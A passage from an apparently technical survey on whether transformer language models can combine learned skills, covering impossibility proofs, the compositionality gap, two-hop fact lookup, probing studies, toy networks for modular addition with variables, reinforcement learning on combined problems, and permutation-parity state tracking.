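| The trained network has the parts but does not use them | A correct intermediate result inside the network, and an intervention that makes the network use it | Signs that the network never computed the result |

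A low score on a test is compatible with all three claims, and also with a network that simply lacks one of the skills.

### A limit for one layer, and a network built by hand

The best-known proof of impossibility concerns function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a text that lists the mothers of *n* people, then the professions of *n* possible mothers, and asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single attention layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

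$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

where *H* is the number of heads, *d* is how many numbers each head outputs, and *p* is the number of bits used for each number.

The proof translates the problem into one about messages between three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send messages to Xavier, but not to each other.

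1. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen.
2. Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen, so her message has to cover every possible mother. There are $n^n$ possible lists of professions, and she needs $n \log_2 n$ bits to tell Xavier which one she has.
3. If she sends fewer bits, at least two different lists lead to the same message. Those lists differ for at least one mother, and if the question happens to concern her, Xavier can't know the answer.

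A single attention layer is in Xavier's position. Each head's output is a fraction, and the tokens that list the professions contribute $d$ numbers to its numerator and one to its denominator. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, they contribute $H(d+1)p$ bits in total. As in the proof that one head can't compute the parity of two bits, no token has information about the others yet, so this contribution can't depend on who John's mother is.

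For a layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 12,480 bits. The limit takes effect at about 1,220 people. Peng and colleagues also prove that the layer's error rate on random lists and questions is at least

$$\frac{n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3\,n\log_2 n}$$

which comes to 14% for 2,000 people. They give examples of language models making such mistakes with far fewer names, but the theorem can't explain those mistakes, since language models have many layers. A second lookup can use the result of the first if it takes place in a later layer, and the construction of Sanford and colleagues needs only three layers for two hops.

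More layers don't fully remove the problem. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats each layer as a round of messages and proves that composition is still hard for a network with several layers when the sequence of compositions is lengthened to match the number of layers. These theorems establish the strongest of the three claims, but only for inputs that are large relative to the network.

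*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a hand-built network that is evidence against the view that transformers can never combine symbolic skills. The network's task is to infer a template from one example and apply it to new material. Given that "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", it must rearrange "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" in the same way. It must also do this with meaningless strings, where knowledge of English does not help.

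Smolensky and colleagues wrote a program as a list of rules, each of which changes a shared workspace when the workspace's contents meet the rule's condition. They then translated the program into the weights of a modified transformer. Such a program contains everything in the second premise: the conditions determine which skill is used, the list of rules sets the order, and the shared workspace makes each result readable. Smolensky and colleagues also prove that their rule language can express any computation a computer can perform.

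This result shows that a network similar to a transformer can combine symbolic skills reliably if someone sets its weights. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Peng and colleagues, which limits what a single layer of a given size can do. Smolensky and colleagues leave open how training could produce such weights and whether trained language models contain anything like them.

### How many failures to expect from errors in the parts

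Before we can blame a failure on composition, we need to know how often a network would fail just because its parts sometimes go wrong. We can divide the puzzle into five steps: bind x to 1, bind z to 0, look up y, combine the first two bits, and combine the result with the third. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

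A network that combines its skills perfectly would therefore complete all the steps in only 77% of such puzzles. If the actual figure is 60%, the 17-point difference needs another explanation.

Even if the errors are not independent, they would still leave the network getting all five steps right at least 75% of the time. The rate would be 75% if no two errors occurred in the same puzzle, and 95% if all the errors occurred in the same puzzles. A result below 75% must therefore have some cause besides the measured errors.

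The baseline for the final answer is higher because errors can cancel. A wrong value for x carries over to y and leaves the parity unchanged. An even number of errors in the other four steps also leaves it unchanged, so we should expect about 83% of final answers to be correct. A network that scored 77% on the final answers would be doing worse than we would expect from its accuracy on the individual steps.

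All these figures are based on the assumption that each step is as reliable inside the puzzle as it is alone. A lookup that works 95% of the time in a short text may do worse in a long one, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments with filler text suggest.

### Better arithmetic, same word problems

If weak arithmetic limits a model's score on word problems, better arithmetic should raise that score. Huang and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They taught it a written method for hard multiplications, in which 12 × 43.5 becomes 12 × 40 + 12 × 3 + 12 × 0.5. Its accuracy on such multiplications rose from 23% to 93%.

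They then tested the model on school maths problems from GSM8K, which they had made harder by using longer numbers. A version trained only on word problems scored 13.60%, and the version with the additional arithmetic training scored 13.76%.

This is far below what the baseline predicts. In a problem with one hard multiplication, the chance of getting that step right should have roughly quadrupled. The model's written answers suggest that it fell short because, when a multiplication came up inside a story, it didn't use the method it had learned. In a problem about shoe sales, for example, it still wrote 31 × 25 = 775 in one go instead of splitting the multiplication up.

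A further stage of training, on word problems whose solutions used the new method, raised the score to about 28%. The same stage without the arithmetic training brought the score to nearly 25%, so most of the improvement came from the combined examples, and the separate arithmetic practice added only three or four points. The improvement is therefore not good evidence that the model already had the skill and only had to learn when to use it.

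### The compositionality gap

Average scores on the parts can mislead, because the parts that a model gets wrong may be the ones that the combined questions need. A better method is to test the parts of each question separately. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced this as the compositionality gap in 2022. For questions with two parts, it is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with both parts right but the whole wrong}}{\text{questions with both parts right}}$$

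The gap is meant to exclude questions that the model fails because it doesn't know one of the facts. Yu and colleagues object that it still counts some of these as failures to combine facts. A model might give the right year for an event once and the wrong year when the wording changes. It would then pass the check on that fact but fail the combined question, even though it can combine facts.

Yu and colleagues therefore made the check stricter. Their questions are about the order of historical events, for example whether the French Revolution or the first powered flight came first. A question counts only if the model gives each fact correctly in several paraphrases and also answers each part correctly by itself. They compared three models that were almost equally reliable on single facts but had received different training after the initial phase:

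| Model | Main method of later training | Reliability on single facts | Failures on questions with two facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 87.7% | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 89.9% | 3 of 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | Imitation of written reasoning | 88.0% | 9 of 19 |

The samples are small, but the difference between the first and last rows is unlikely to be luck. If the two models were equally good, the chance of all nine failures coming from DeepHermes-3 would be about one in a thousand. We can't tell from the table whether the training method caused the difference, because the models also differ in architecture and data.

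Unstable recall is unlikely to explain DeepHermes-3's result. To fail 47% of the questions for that reason, the model would have to recall each fact incorrectly about 27% of the time, even though it had just given the same facts correctly in every paraphrase. The two events were also more than 50 years apart, so an error of a few years would not have changed the answer.

The objection still holds for some of the failures. When Yu and colleagues left out the check for stability, overall failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher. They also examined 251 failures that had passed both checks and found that 70 were due to scoring or formatting, although the reasoning was essentially correct. In the other 181, the models lost an intermediate value, confused the boundaries of a period or made a similar mistake.

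Questions with more facts were much harder. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed about 70% of the questions in a group where most needed four facts. Some of the difficulty comes from the type of question rather than the number of facts. With four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38% of the questions about which events came after a given one, but 93% of those that required putting all the events in order.

A model can answer every part of a question correctly and still get the combined question wrong, even when the prompt contains the facts. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented facts about family relations, places and numbers, so that it had nothing to recall from training. It answered all the parts correctly in only 36 of 165 cases, and in 32 of those 36 it got the combined question wrong.

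A model of this size can learn to avoid many of these failures. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on combined questions with two and four facts, its failure rate in the four-fact group fell from 70% to 24%, while its reliability on single facts hardly changed.

### Right answers without the parts

A model can also answer a combined question correctly without being able to answer its parts. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B two documents and a question that required both. In one example, the model had to name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a certain film. The first document identified her as Shirley Temple, and the second gave her position.

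When all the texts were in English, 7% of the correct answers came from cases where the model got the question about the first document wrong but the one about the second right. The figure was 33% when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language.

The model still used the first document in these cases. Meng and colleagues measured how much each document contributed to the answer by removing words and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total. Adding other documents on similar topics also reduced accuracy sharply. The model seems to have used the information without taking the step the researchers had in mind, so the network may not divide the task into their two questions.

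Meng and colleagues also report the opposite failure, in which the model gets both parts right but the whole wrong. This made up as much as 18% of all wrong answers. That figure is a share of the wrong answers, whereas the compositionality gap is a share of the questions whose parts were both right. Suppose a model gets both parts right in 60 of 100 questions but the whole wrong in 15 of those 60, and gets the whole wrong in 45 of the 100 overall. The compositionality gap is then 15/60, or 25%, while the measure Meng and colleagues use is 15/45, or 33%.

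When a question relies on facts learned in training, a model may also reach the correct answer through a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without working out the year, because that name often appeared near hers in the training text. They therefore removed questions whose first and last terms might have appeared together in that text.

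### Why the second lookup can fail

Researchers can rule out such shortcuts by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports training Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts, then asking them questions that required combining two facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they sometimes succeeded when one of the facts was real.

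Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation from a small network whose training they controlled completely. They made up 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. An 8-layer transformer learned all the facts individually. It also learned 273,600 two-hop combinations, but 5% of the facts never appeared in any of these. The test questions combined facts in ways the network had not seen:

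| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeared in combinations | Appeared in combinations | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Learned only individually | Appeared in combinations | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Appeared in combinations | Learned only individually | Near chance | 97% |
| Learned only individually | Learned only individually | Near chance | 84% |

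The question "Who is the teacher of Ann's mother?" takes two lookups, first to find that Ann's mother is Eve and then to find Eve's teacher. The standard network had learned every fact it needed, but it couldn't use a fact for the second lookup if it had learned that fact only in isolation. Zhang and colleagues traced this failure to the layers where the two lookups take place.

1. By layer 5, the network has formed a vector for Eve at the position of the word "mother".
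2. The upper layers have to combine this vector with "teacher" to find Eve's teacher.
3. When the network learned who Eve's teacher was as a single fact, "Eve" was an input token, and the lower layers found the answer. The upper layers only had to turn it into a prediction.

The upper layers had therefore never learned to look up this fact. To confirm that the first hop worked, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector for the middle entity with one from a different fact that led to the same entity. As training went on, the network answered correctly after a growing share of these replacements, so the vector came to represent the entity regardless of which fact had produced it. They also used a linear formula to predict the final layer's vector from the one at layer 5. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions. This suggests that, for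 single facts, the upper layers do little more than convert an answer they already have.

Two changes repaired the second hop. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the missing facts, with vectors instead of input tokens and without any two-hop examples. Accuracy rose substantially with the same architecture, so the network had been capable of better results than ordinary training had produced.

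In the other, they built a looped network that runs its input through the same four layers twice, so the layers that look up a fact from an input token also perform the second hop. For this to work, the vector for Eve halfway through has to resemble the vector for the token "Eve" at the start. Training brought the two vectors close together, whereas in the standard network they had almost nothing in common. The looped network also did well, though less so, on Wikidata facts in ordinary language. It scored 79% when only the second fact had not appeared in a combination during training, and 66% when neither fact had.

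This explanation applies to facts stored in the weights, which are available only in the layers that have learned them. In the puzzle about x, y and z, the facts are instead in the text, where heads in any layer can read them. That may be why Wu and colleagues' network could use one head for two different hops. But a head in a later layer must still be able to use the result of the first lookup as a query, so the form of an intermediate result matters in both cases.

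### Correct values that do not reach the answer

The standard network of Zhang and colleagues never computes the result of the second lookup. Other models seem to compute the right value and then give a different answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, such as "p" in "apple". The right answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Most of the models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1 regardless of the word, while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

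Yet linear probes at the last token of the word recovered the right count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. The probes worked on words they had not been trained on, and even when the model's answer was wrong.

To find where the count was lost, Datta and colleagues took vectors from intermediate layers and applied the network's final matrix to them. This method, called the logit lens, gives the prediction the network would make if it stopped at that layer. The last two layers shifted probability from the right answer to a wrong one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer accounted for about 4 percentage points of the shift, the attention heads in the last layer for about 9, and the MLP in the last layer for about 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of a shift of about 7.5 points.

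Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the correct answer. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the count is present. Their measure also rises when a component favours a wrong answer without acting on the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, than at the end of the word. Some of the information may therefore not reach the last token, which would be a routing problem. Removing the suspected components and checking whether the models then count correctly would be a stronger test.

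*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in models that had to count repeated tokens. A linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B, which gave wrong answers, explained 93% of the variation in the count. In two Qwen2.5 models that solved the task, it explained only 86% and 84%.

### How much written steps help

If a model can't use an intermediate result in its internal form, writing the result down should help, because it then becomes an ordinary input token. In the question about Ann's mother, once the model has written "Eve", finding Eve's teacher is a single lookup of the kind it was trained on.

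Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered. This corrected 13 of 18 failures in the four-fact group, 7 of 10 in the six-fact group and 3 of 4 in the eight-fact group. The effect depended strongly on the type of question. The failure rate fell to 4% on questions that asked for events in order, but the model still failed 53% of those that asked which events came after a given one.

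Meng and colleagues found that asking Gemma-3-27B to think step by step corrected only some of the cases in which it had answered both parts of a question correctly but not the whole. Giving it the two separate questions as a guide helped much more, raising its average score from 7 to 40 out of 100 on a measure of how well the words of an answer match the correct one. Written steps make intermediate results readable, but the model still has to choose the steps and their order, which the separate questions supply.

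Some newer models can combine remembered facts without writing out intermediate steps. Redwood Research tested this with questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, which was better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

When Gemini 3 Pro had to answer at once, its accuracy also fell faster than independent errors would predict. If its 60% accuracy on two-hop questions means that each hop succeeds 77% of the time, it should have answered 46% of three-hop questions correctly, but it answered 34%. This comparison is rough, since the three-hop questions may have involved more obscure facts.

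## Training one network to combine two skills

The training text of a commercial language model is mostly secret, so when the model combines two skills, we can't tell whether it has a general ability to do so or was trained on similar combinations. Exoo and colleagues avoided this problem by training a very small transformer from scratch on sums with variables, such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?". The network needs variable binding to find the value of b, and modular addition to compute the sum.

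The numbers run from 0 to 58 and addition is modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are 12 variables, and each sum contains zero, one or two of them. The network has two layers with one attention head each, uses vectors of 128 numbers, and has an MLP only in the second layer. Every prompt has 16 tokens. The first 12 hold the assignments, with padding scattered among them at random so that the network can't rely on fixed locations. The last four are the plus sign, the two terms and the equals sign, in that order.

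Exoo and colleagues withheld two kinds of combination from training. They removed about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, "c = 1, c + 3" was missing too. They also kept two variables out of the first position in the sum and two others out of the second. The network scored 99.4% on the withheld pairs and 99.6% on variables in the withheld positions.

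### One prompt through both layers

Take the prompt "b = 17, 14 + b", which the network reads as b, 17, padding, +, 14, b, =.

1. In layer 1, the head at 17 attends to the token just before it and writes a marked copy of b into the residual stream at 17.
2. Also in layer 1, the head at "=" attends to the two terms of the sum and collects marked copies of 14 and b.
3. In layer 2, the marked b at "=" matches the marked b at 17, so the head attends to 17. It also attends to 14, which is already a number, and adds up the value vectors of 17 and 14.
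4. The MLP turns this sum of vectors into a prediction of 31.

The first three steps are a modified induction circuit. They would work equally well for "b + 14", because the head at "=" collects both terms whatever their order.

The wave-shaped patterns in the MLP's neurons add numbers by treating them as angles on a circle. The version of this method that Exoo and colleagues use in their theory follows a construction by Andrey Gromov from 2023. Let $\omega = e^{2\pi i/59}$, which stands for 1/59 of a full turn. Unit *j* represents the number *n* as $\omega^{jn}$, and it squares the sum of its two inputs:

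$$\left(\omega^{jn} + \omega^{jm}\right)^2 = \omega^{2jn} + \omega^{2jm} + 2\,\omega^{j(n+m)}$$

To score a candidate answer *c*, the output weights multiply this by $\omega^{-jc}$ and average over all 59 values of *j*. Each term then cancels out unless its exponent is zero, which gives

$$\text{score}(c) = 2\cdot\mathbf{1}\{c = n+m\} + \mathbf{1}\{c = 2n\} + \mathbf{1}\{c = 2m\} \pmod{59}$$

For 14 and 17, the answer 31 scores 2, the answers 28 and 34 score 1, and every other answer scores 0. The trained network uses cosine waves instead of complex numbers.

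### Evidence that variables and constants share the adder

To check whether the network had learned separate methods for adding plain numbers and adding variables, Exoo and colleagues compared the vector at "=" just before the MLP across prompts. The vectors were very similar when the underlying sum was the same, as in "3 + 4" and "b = 3, b + 4", and much less similar otherwise. The vector also pointed in almost the same direction as the sum of the two numbers' value vectors.

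They then removed the rest of the network and fed the MLP only those sums of value vectors. It gave the right answer for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%), which shows that the adder works in isolation. The evidence that the network uses the adder for prompts with variables is mainly that the vectors are similar. Pasting the vector from a prompt with plain numbers into one with variables would be a more direct test.

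If this account is right, the lookup produces the value of b in the same form as a number written directly into the sum, so the adder needs no separate training for variables. This would solve the problem of form that kept the standard network of Zhang and colleagues from using the result of its first lookup in its second.

### Addition first, then lookup

In the first 5,000 training steps, the network learned the last operation, adding plain numbers, almost perfectly, while the mechanism for handling variables formed slowly. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy on most sums with variables jumped. Before the jump, the layer-1 head at "=" attended to a term only if it was a number. Afterwards, it attended to both terms, and the second layer matched each marked name to itself.

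For another 9,000 steps, the network still failed completely when the second place held a variable that had never appeared there during training. The layer-1 head at "=" gave that variable less attention than it gave other variables, so the second layer didn't find its number. The network corrected this between steps 14,500 and 16,000, although it still had no examples with that variable in second place. Practice with the variable in first place presumably strengthened attention to its name in general. The 99.6% therefore depends on long training, and the same test at step 10,000 would have shown the network recombining its skills only partly.

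Exoo and colleagues also varied the mix of training data, training each version for 30,000 steps. To handle two-variable sums in general, the network needed about one of them for every five sums of plain numbers. To add unfamiliar pairs of plain numbers, it had to train on at least a quarter of all pairs, or about 870.

### Why addition helps the network learn the lookup

Exoo and colleagues also proved a theorem about how training can connect the two skills. It concerns a single step of gradient descent in a simplified model, and it makes these assumptions:

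- The first layer already copies the variable names to the right places.
- The MLP already adds by the formula above.
- The second head starts by attending mainly to a number in the sum, with only a little weight on every other position.
- Each example has one assignment and one variable in the sum.
- The token vectors are perpendicular to each other, and the initial predictions are close to uniform.

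In "b = 17, 14 + b", the second head therefore puts much of its weight on 14 and a little on 17. Because the MLP squares its input, its score for 31 contains the product of these two weights. Moving more weight to 17 raises the score, so the gradient pushes attention towards 17. Over many examples, the assigned number and its position vary at random and their effects average out. The match between the marked name at the number and the marked name at "=" remains. The main change to the head's attention matrix is

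$$\sum_{v} r_v\,(r_v + p)^\top$$

where $r_v$ is the marked copy of variable *v* and *p* is the position vector of "=". For a query about b, this adds 2 to the score of the number assigned to b and 1 to the score of any other assigned number. One step can thus produce a preference for the right variable even when the text contains several assignments.

The theorem explains why a working adder makes the lookup easier to learn, but it assumes without proof that the network learns addition first. The other terms in the update are small only if there are far more numbers and positions than variables. The actual network had 59 numbers, 16 positions and 12 variables, so it doesn't fit this condition well.

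The experiment has limits too. The network is tiny, and Exoo and colleagues analysed one training run in detail. A second run had the same two jumps in accuracy at different times, but its late gap was for a variable in first place instead of second. More important for the question of composition, every variable and every number appeared in combined examples during training, so the tests required only new combinations of parts the network had already used in other combinations.

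Another small network recombines familiar parts by a different mechanism. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a transformer with a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder that learns the meaning of made-up symbols from its prompt. For example, the prompt says that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "B S D" means "pink blue pink". The network must then work out "A S B". Its circuit first replaces each colour in the worked example with the position of the matching symbol in "B S D", which gives "third, first, third". It then fills those positions with the colours of the symbols in "A S B", which gives "blue red blue". The network scored 94% on new combinations of symbols and functions, but it too was trained on the combined task from the start, with 10,000 examples.

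### People who never appeared in a combination

The theorem suggests that without such practice, the network in the simplified model couldn't look up a variable that appeared only in assignments. The attention matrix gains one term per variable, and the term for b comes only from sums that contain b, so a variable missing from the sums would get no term.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test with facts about people. The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer, a friend, an enemy and other attributes, and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on their biographies. For some people, the training text could also include facts that take two lookups, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The others appeared only in separate biographies, and their friends and enemies were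 also from this second group.

A model trained without any two-hop text answered 97% of single-fact questions about the second group correctly. It answered about 1% of two-hop questions correctly, but would have answered about 94% if two lookups in a row were as reliable as two separate ones. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions about other people didn't help, and models with up to 774 million parameters did no better.

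Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding facts about the first group to the training text, eight of which included two-hop facts. The best raised accuracy on two-hop questions about this group to 76%, even for people left out of the fine-tuning. For the second group, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% every time. Some of the additions also damaged the models' knowledge of single facts about the second group, which might help explain the failure. But with one of the additions, a model with a Llama-style architecture still had 99% accuracy on single facts and only 1% on two-hop questions.

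Accuracy also depended on whether the combined text named the friend. Text that named the friend before giving the friend's birthday left accuracy at 2% when used alone, even for the first group. Text that, like the questions, didn't name the friend raised it to between 54% and 71%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near 1% even in the first group.

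Their claim that exposure to combinations is necessary for answering such questions without written steps is too strong for all transformers. The looped network of Zhang and colleagues could answer most questions that combined two facts it had learned only individually. Its test was easier in one way, because the people in those facts could still appear in combinations of other facts.

The results of Karmim and colleagues don't contradict those of Exoo and colleagues. Exoo and colleagues withheld certain places and pairs but let every variable take part in sums, while Karmim and colleagues withheld whole people from every combination. Also, the value of b in Exoo and colleagues' task is in the prompt, while a friend's birthday in Karmim and colleagues' task is in the weights. Neither study varied these two factors separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference in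 results.

### Practice in combination can leave skills in conflict

Training a network on examples that combine skills doesn't guarantee that the skills will work together properly. *Shattered Compositionality* trained transformers with about 10 million parameters on tasks where every example needs several subskills. One task was to add four numbers of up to three digits each. The networks learned the higher digits before the lower ones, even when they had to write the units first. A network with 100 million parameters and a pretrained model with a billion did the same.

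The proposed explanation is that networks learn the easiest correlations first. If the other digits are random, a tens digit in one input gives no information about the tens digit of the sum unless it is combined with the carry from the tens to the hundreds. The thousands digit of the sum is correlated with the hundreds digits of the inputs from the start. To test this explanation, the researchers stopped training the networks on the thousands digit and left the rest of the task unchanged. Error rates on the three lower digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing. Learning the lower digits therefore depended on learning the thousands digit, which a person would learn after them, much as the lookup of Exoo and colleagues depended on the adder.

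On other tasks, the subskills interfered with each other. To sort numbers, a network should compare their lengths first, then their leading digits, and use later digits only to break ties. The networks learned to use all the digits at about the same time, and sometimes combined digits from different numbers into new ones. For example, 6589 and 6682 might come out as 6582 and 6689. Such errors occurred in 6.6% of test cases where the second and fourth digits implied opposite orders, and in 3.6% where they agreed. The overall error rate on ordinary test examples was 1.7%.

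*Shattered Compositionality* also tested ten open language models on school maths problems with one to six extra clauses, each adding a term to the final sum. All ten did worse with more clauses, often because they left out or repeated a term. This is weaker evidence of conflict between skills, because accuracy would also fall if each extra term only added another chance to make a mistake.

### Reinforcement learning on combined problems

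Large language models usually learn to solve multi-step problems in later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Several studies have asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, use the number puzzle Countdown. Given 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target 16, the model can answer 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They treat each use of an operator as an atomic skill and the shape of the whole expression as the way the skills combine. This lets them separate the ability to solve longer puzzles from the ability to find a new arrangement of operators in a puzzle of familiar length. Other studies often mix up the two.

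Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles at least once. To test whether models could learn arrangements missing from their training puzzles, the researchers removed every puzzle based on the pattern A/B + C, including its extensions to four numbers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to solve such puzzles. Before this training, it could already write these expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, so reinforcement learning may have taught it when to use an arrangement it already knew.

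Some arrangements were harder than others of the same length. When the smallest model answered with an expression that divides one pair of numbers by another, it was right 88% of the time. It was right 61% of the time with expressions like A/(B − C/D), which start with a single number, and 77% of the time when the complicated part came first. The differences were smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 91%, 80% and 83% respectively. Park and colleagues suggest that expressions starting with a single number are harder because the model has to output "A divided by" before it has worked out the rest.

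Countdown doesn't show whether practising the operators separately would have worked as well. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, made that comparison with 24 invented functions that transform strings of letters. Their problems also vary the routing. The third function in a chain might receive only the output of the first, for example, or the outputs of the first two together. All the models first imitated solutions to three-step problems, and then went through 300 steps of reinforcement learning on different data. The test consisted of new four-step problems:

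| Reinforcement learning on | Accuracy on new four-step problems |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| Single functions | 14.8% |
| Three-step problems | 42.6% |

Part of this advantage may come from something other than composition. A three-step problem gives more practice per example, since it uses three functions instead of one, and it is closer in length to the test problems.

In a second, more informative experiment, Kong and colleagues removed 8 of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning, then put them back either alone or inside longer problems. Putting them back alone did little to improve accuracy on longer problems that used them, but putting them back in combinations restored much of the lost accuracy. Similarly, after the researchers removed one routing pattern, training on shorter combinations that contained it restored most of the lost accuracy.

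Skills transferred much better in the other direction. Models trained only on three-step problems also did well on single functions, especially after reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) explains this asymmetry with a formal version of the argument that mastering single skills doesn't guarantee the ability to combine them. The error rate on single skills doesn't limit the error rate on decisions that come up only in combined tasks, such as which skill to use next when several are ready.

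Tests on mathematics gave similar results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two skills separately often reached more than 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to one became an input to the other. This training raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

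Researchers disagree about whether a model needs combined examples before reinforcement learning begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained together small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains when the fine-tuning data included chains of two, but brought no improvement when the data included none, although the model could solve the separate parts. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had. The results of Kong and colleagues can't settle the disagreement, because the models they trained with reinforcement learning on different data had all seen combined solutions beforehand.

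### How far combined practice carries

In most of these studies, practice on separate skills transfers poorly to combined tasks, and some combined practice helps a lot. The studies differ on how far that benefit extends to longer combinations than those in training. The models of Karmim and colleagues learned to answer two-hop questions about some people but still failed on three-hop questions, while *Composition-RL* trained models on pairs of problems and improved their results on chains of three.

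The tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The GPT-2 models had to combine facts from their weights in a single forward pass, and they knew only what the researchers had put in their training text. The models in *Composition-RL* could write out intermediate results, and they had already solved at least 40% of the chains of three without training on pairs. Their earlier training had probably included many combined problems, so the improvement doesn't show that pairs alone would be enough. For the same reason, Exoo and colleagues' ratio of one combined example to five simple ones is specific to their task, and a language model might need far more or far fewer combined examples.

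## When parity becomes a shortcut: tracking a sequence of swaps

Even when a network is trained on a whole task, researchers can't tell in advance which parts it will divide the task into. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a task in which a kind of parity is one part of the answer. They trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects to output the order of the objects after every step. Some models computed the parity separately, and these tended to do worse on long sequences, although they got the parity right for more steps than the order.

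### Why rearrangements can represent other problems

Researchers call this kind of problem state tracking, because the network has to know the current value of a state that changes step by step. Rearrangements of five objects are a useful test because many other state-tracking problems, such as evaluating a logical expression, reduce to them, as David Barrington proved in the 1980s. His proof represents a true statement by a rearrangement and a false one by leaving the objects alone. To evaluate "A and B", we do rearrangement *p* if A is true, do *q* if B is true, undo *p* if A is true, and undo *q* if B is true. The moves cancel out if either statement is false, but not if both are true, because the order of *p* and *q* matters. With five objects, we can choose *p* and *q* so that the resulting rearrangement can represent "true" in a larger expression.

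This reduction also implies that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences, unless a standard conjecture about computational complexity is false (*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, 2026). For three objects, a fixed number of layers is enough.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels of difficulty. The lowest corresponds to programs that never change a variable, the second to programs that do, and the third to programs in which a variable's new value can depend on its old one. Bit parity and rearrangements of three objects belong to the third level, and rearrangements of five objects belong to the fourth.

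### The parity of a rearrangement

We can build any rearrangement by swapping two objects at a time. The rearrangement is odd if this takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. The number of swaps can vary, since we can always swap two objects and swap them back, but its parity can't, because every swap changes whether the number of out-of-order pairs is odd or even. Swapping two neighbours changes that number by one, and swapping two objects with *k* others between them has the same effect as an odd number of neighbour swaps, $2k+1$.

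If one rearrangement takes *p* swaps and the next takes *q*, the two together take *p* + *q*. Parities therefore add modulo 2:

$$\epsilon(s_t) = \epsilon(a_1) + \epsilon(a_2) + \cdots + \epsilon(a_t) \pmod 2$$

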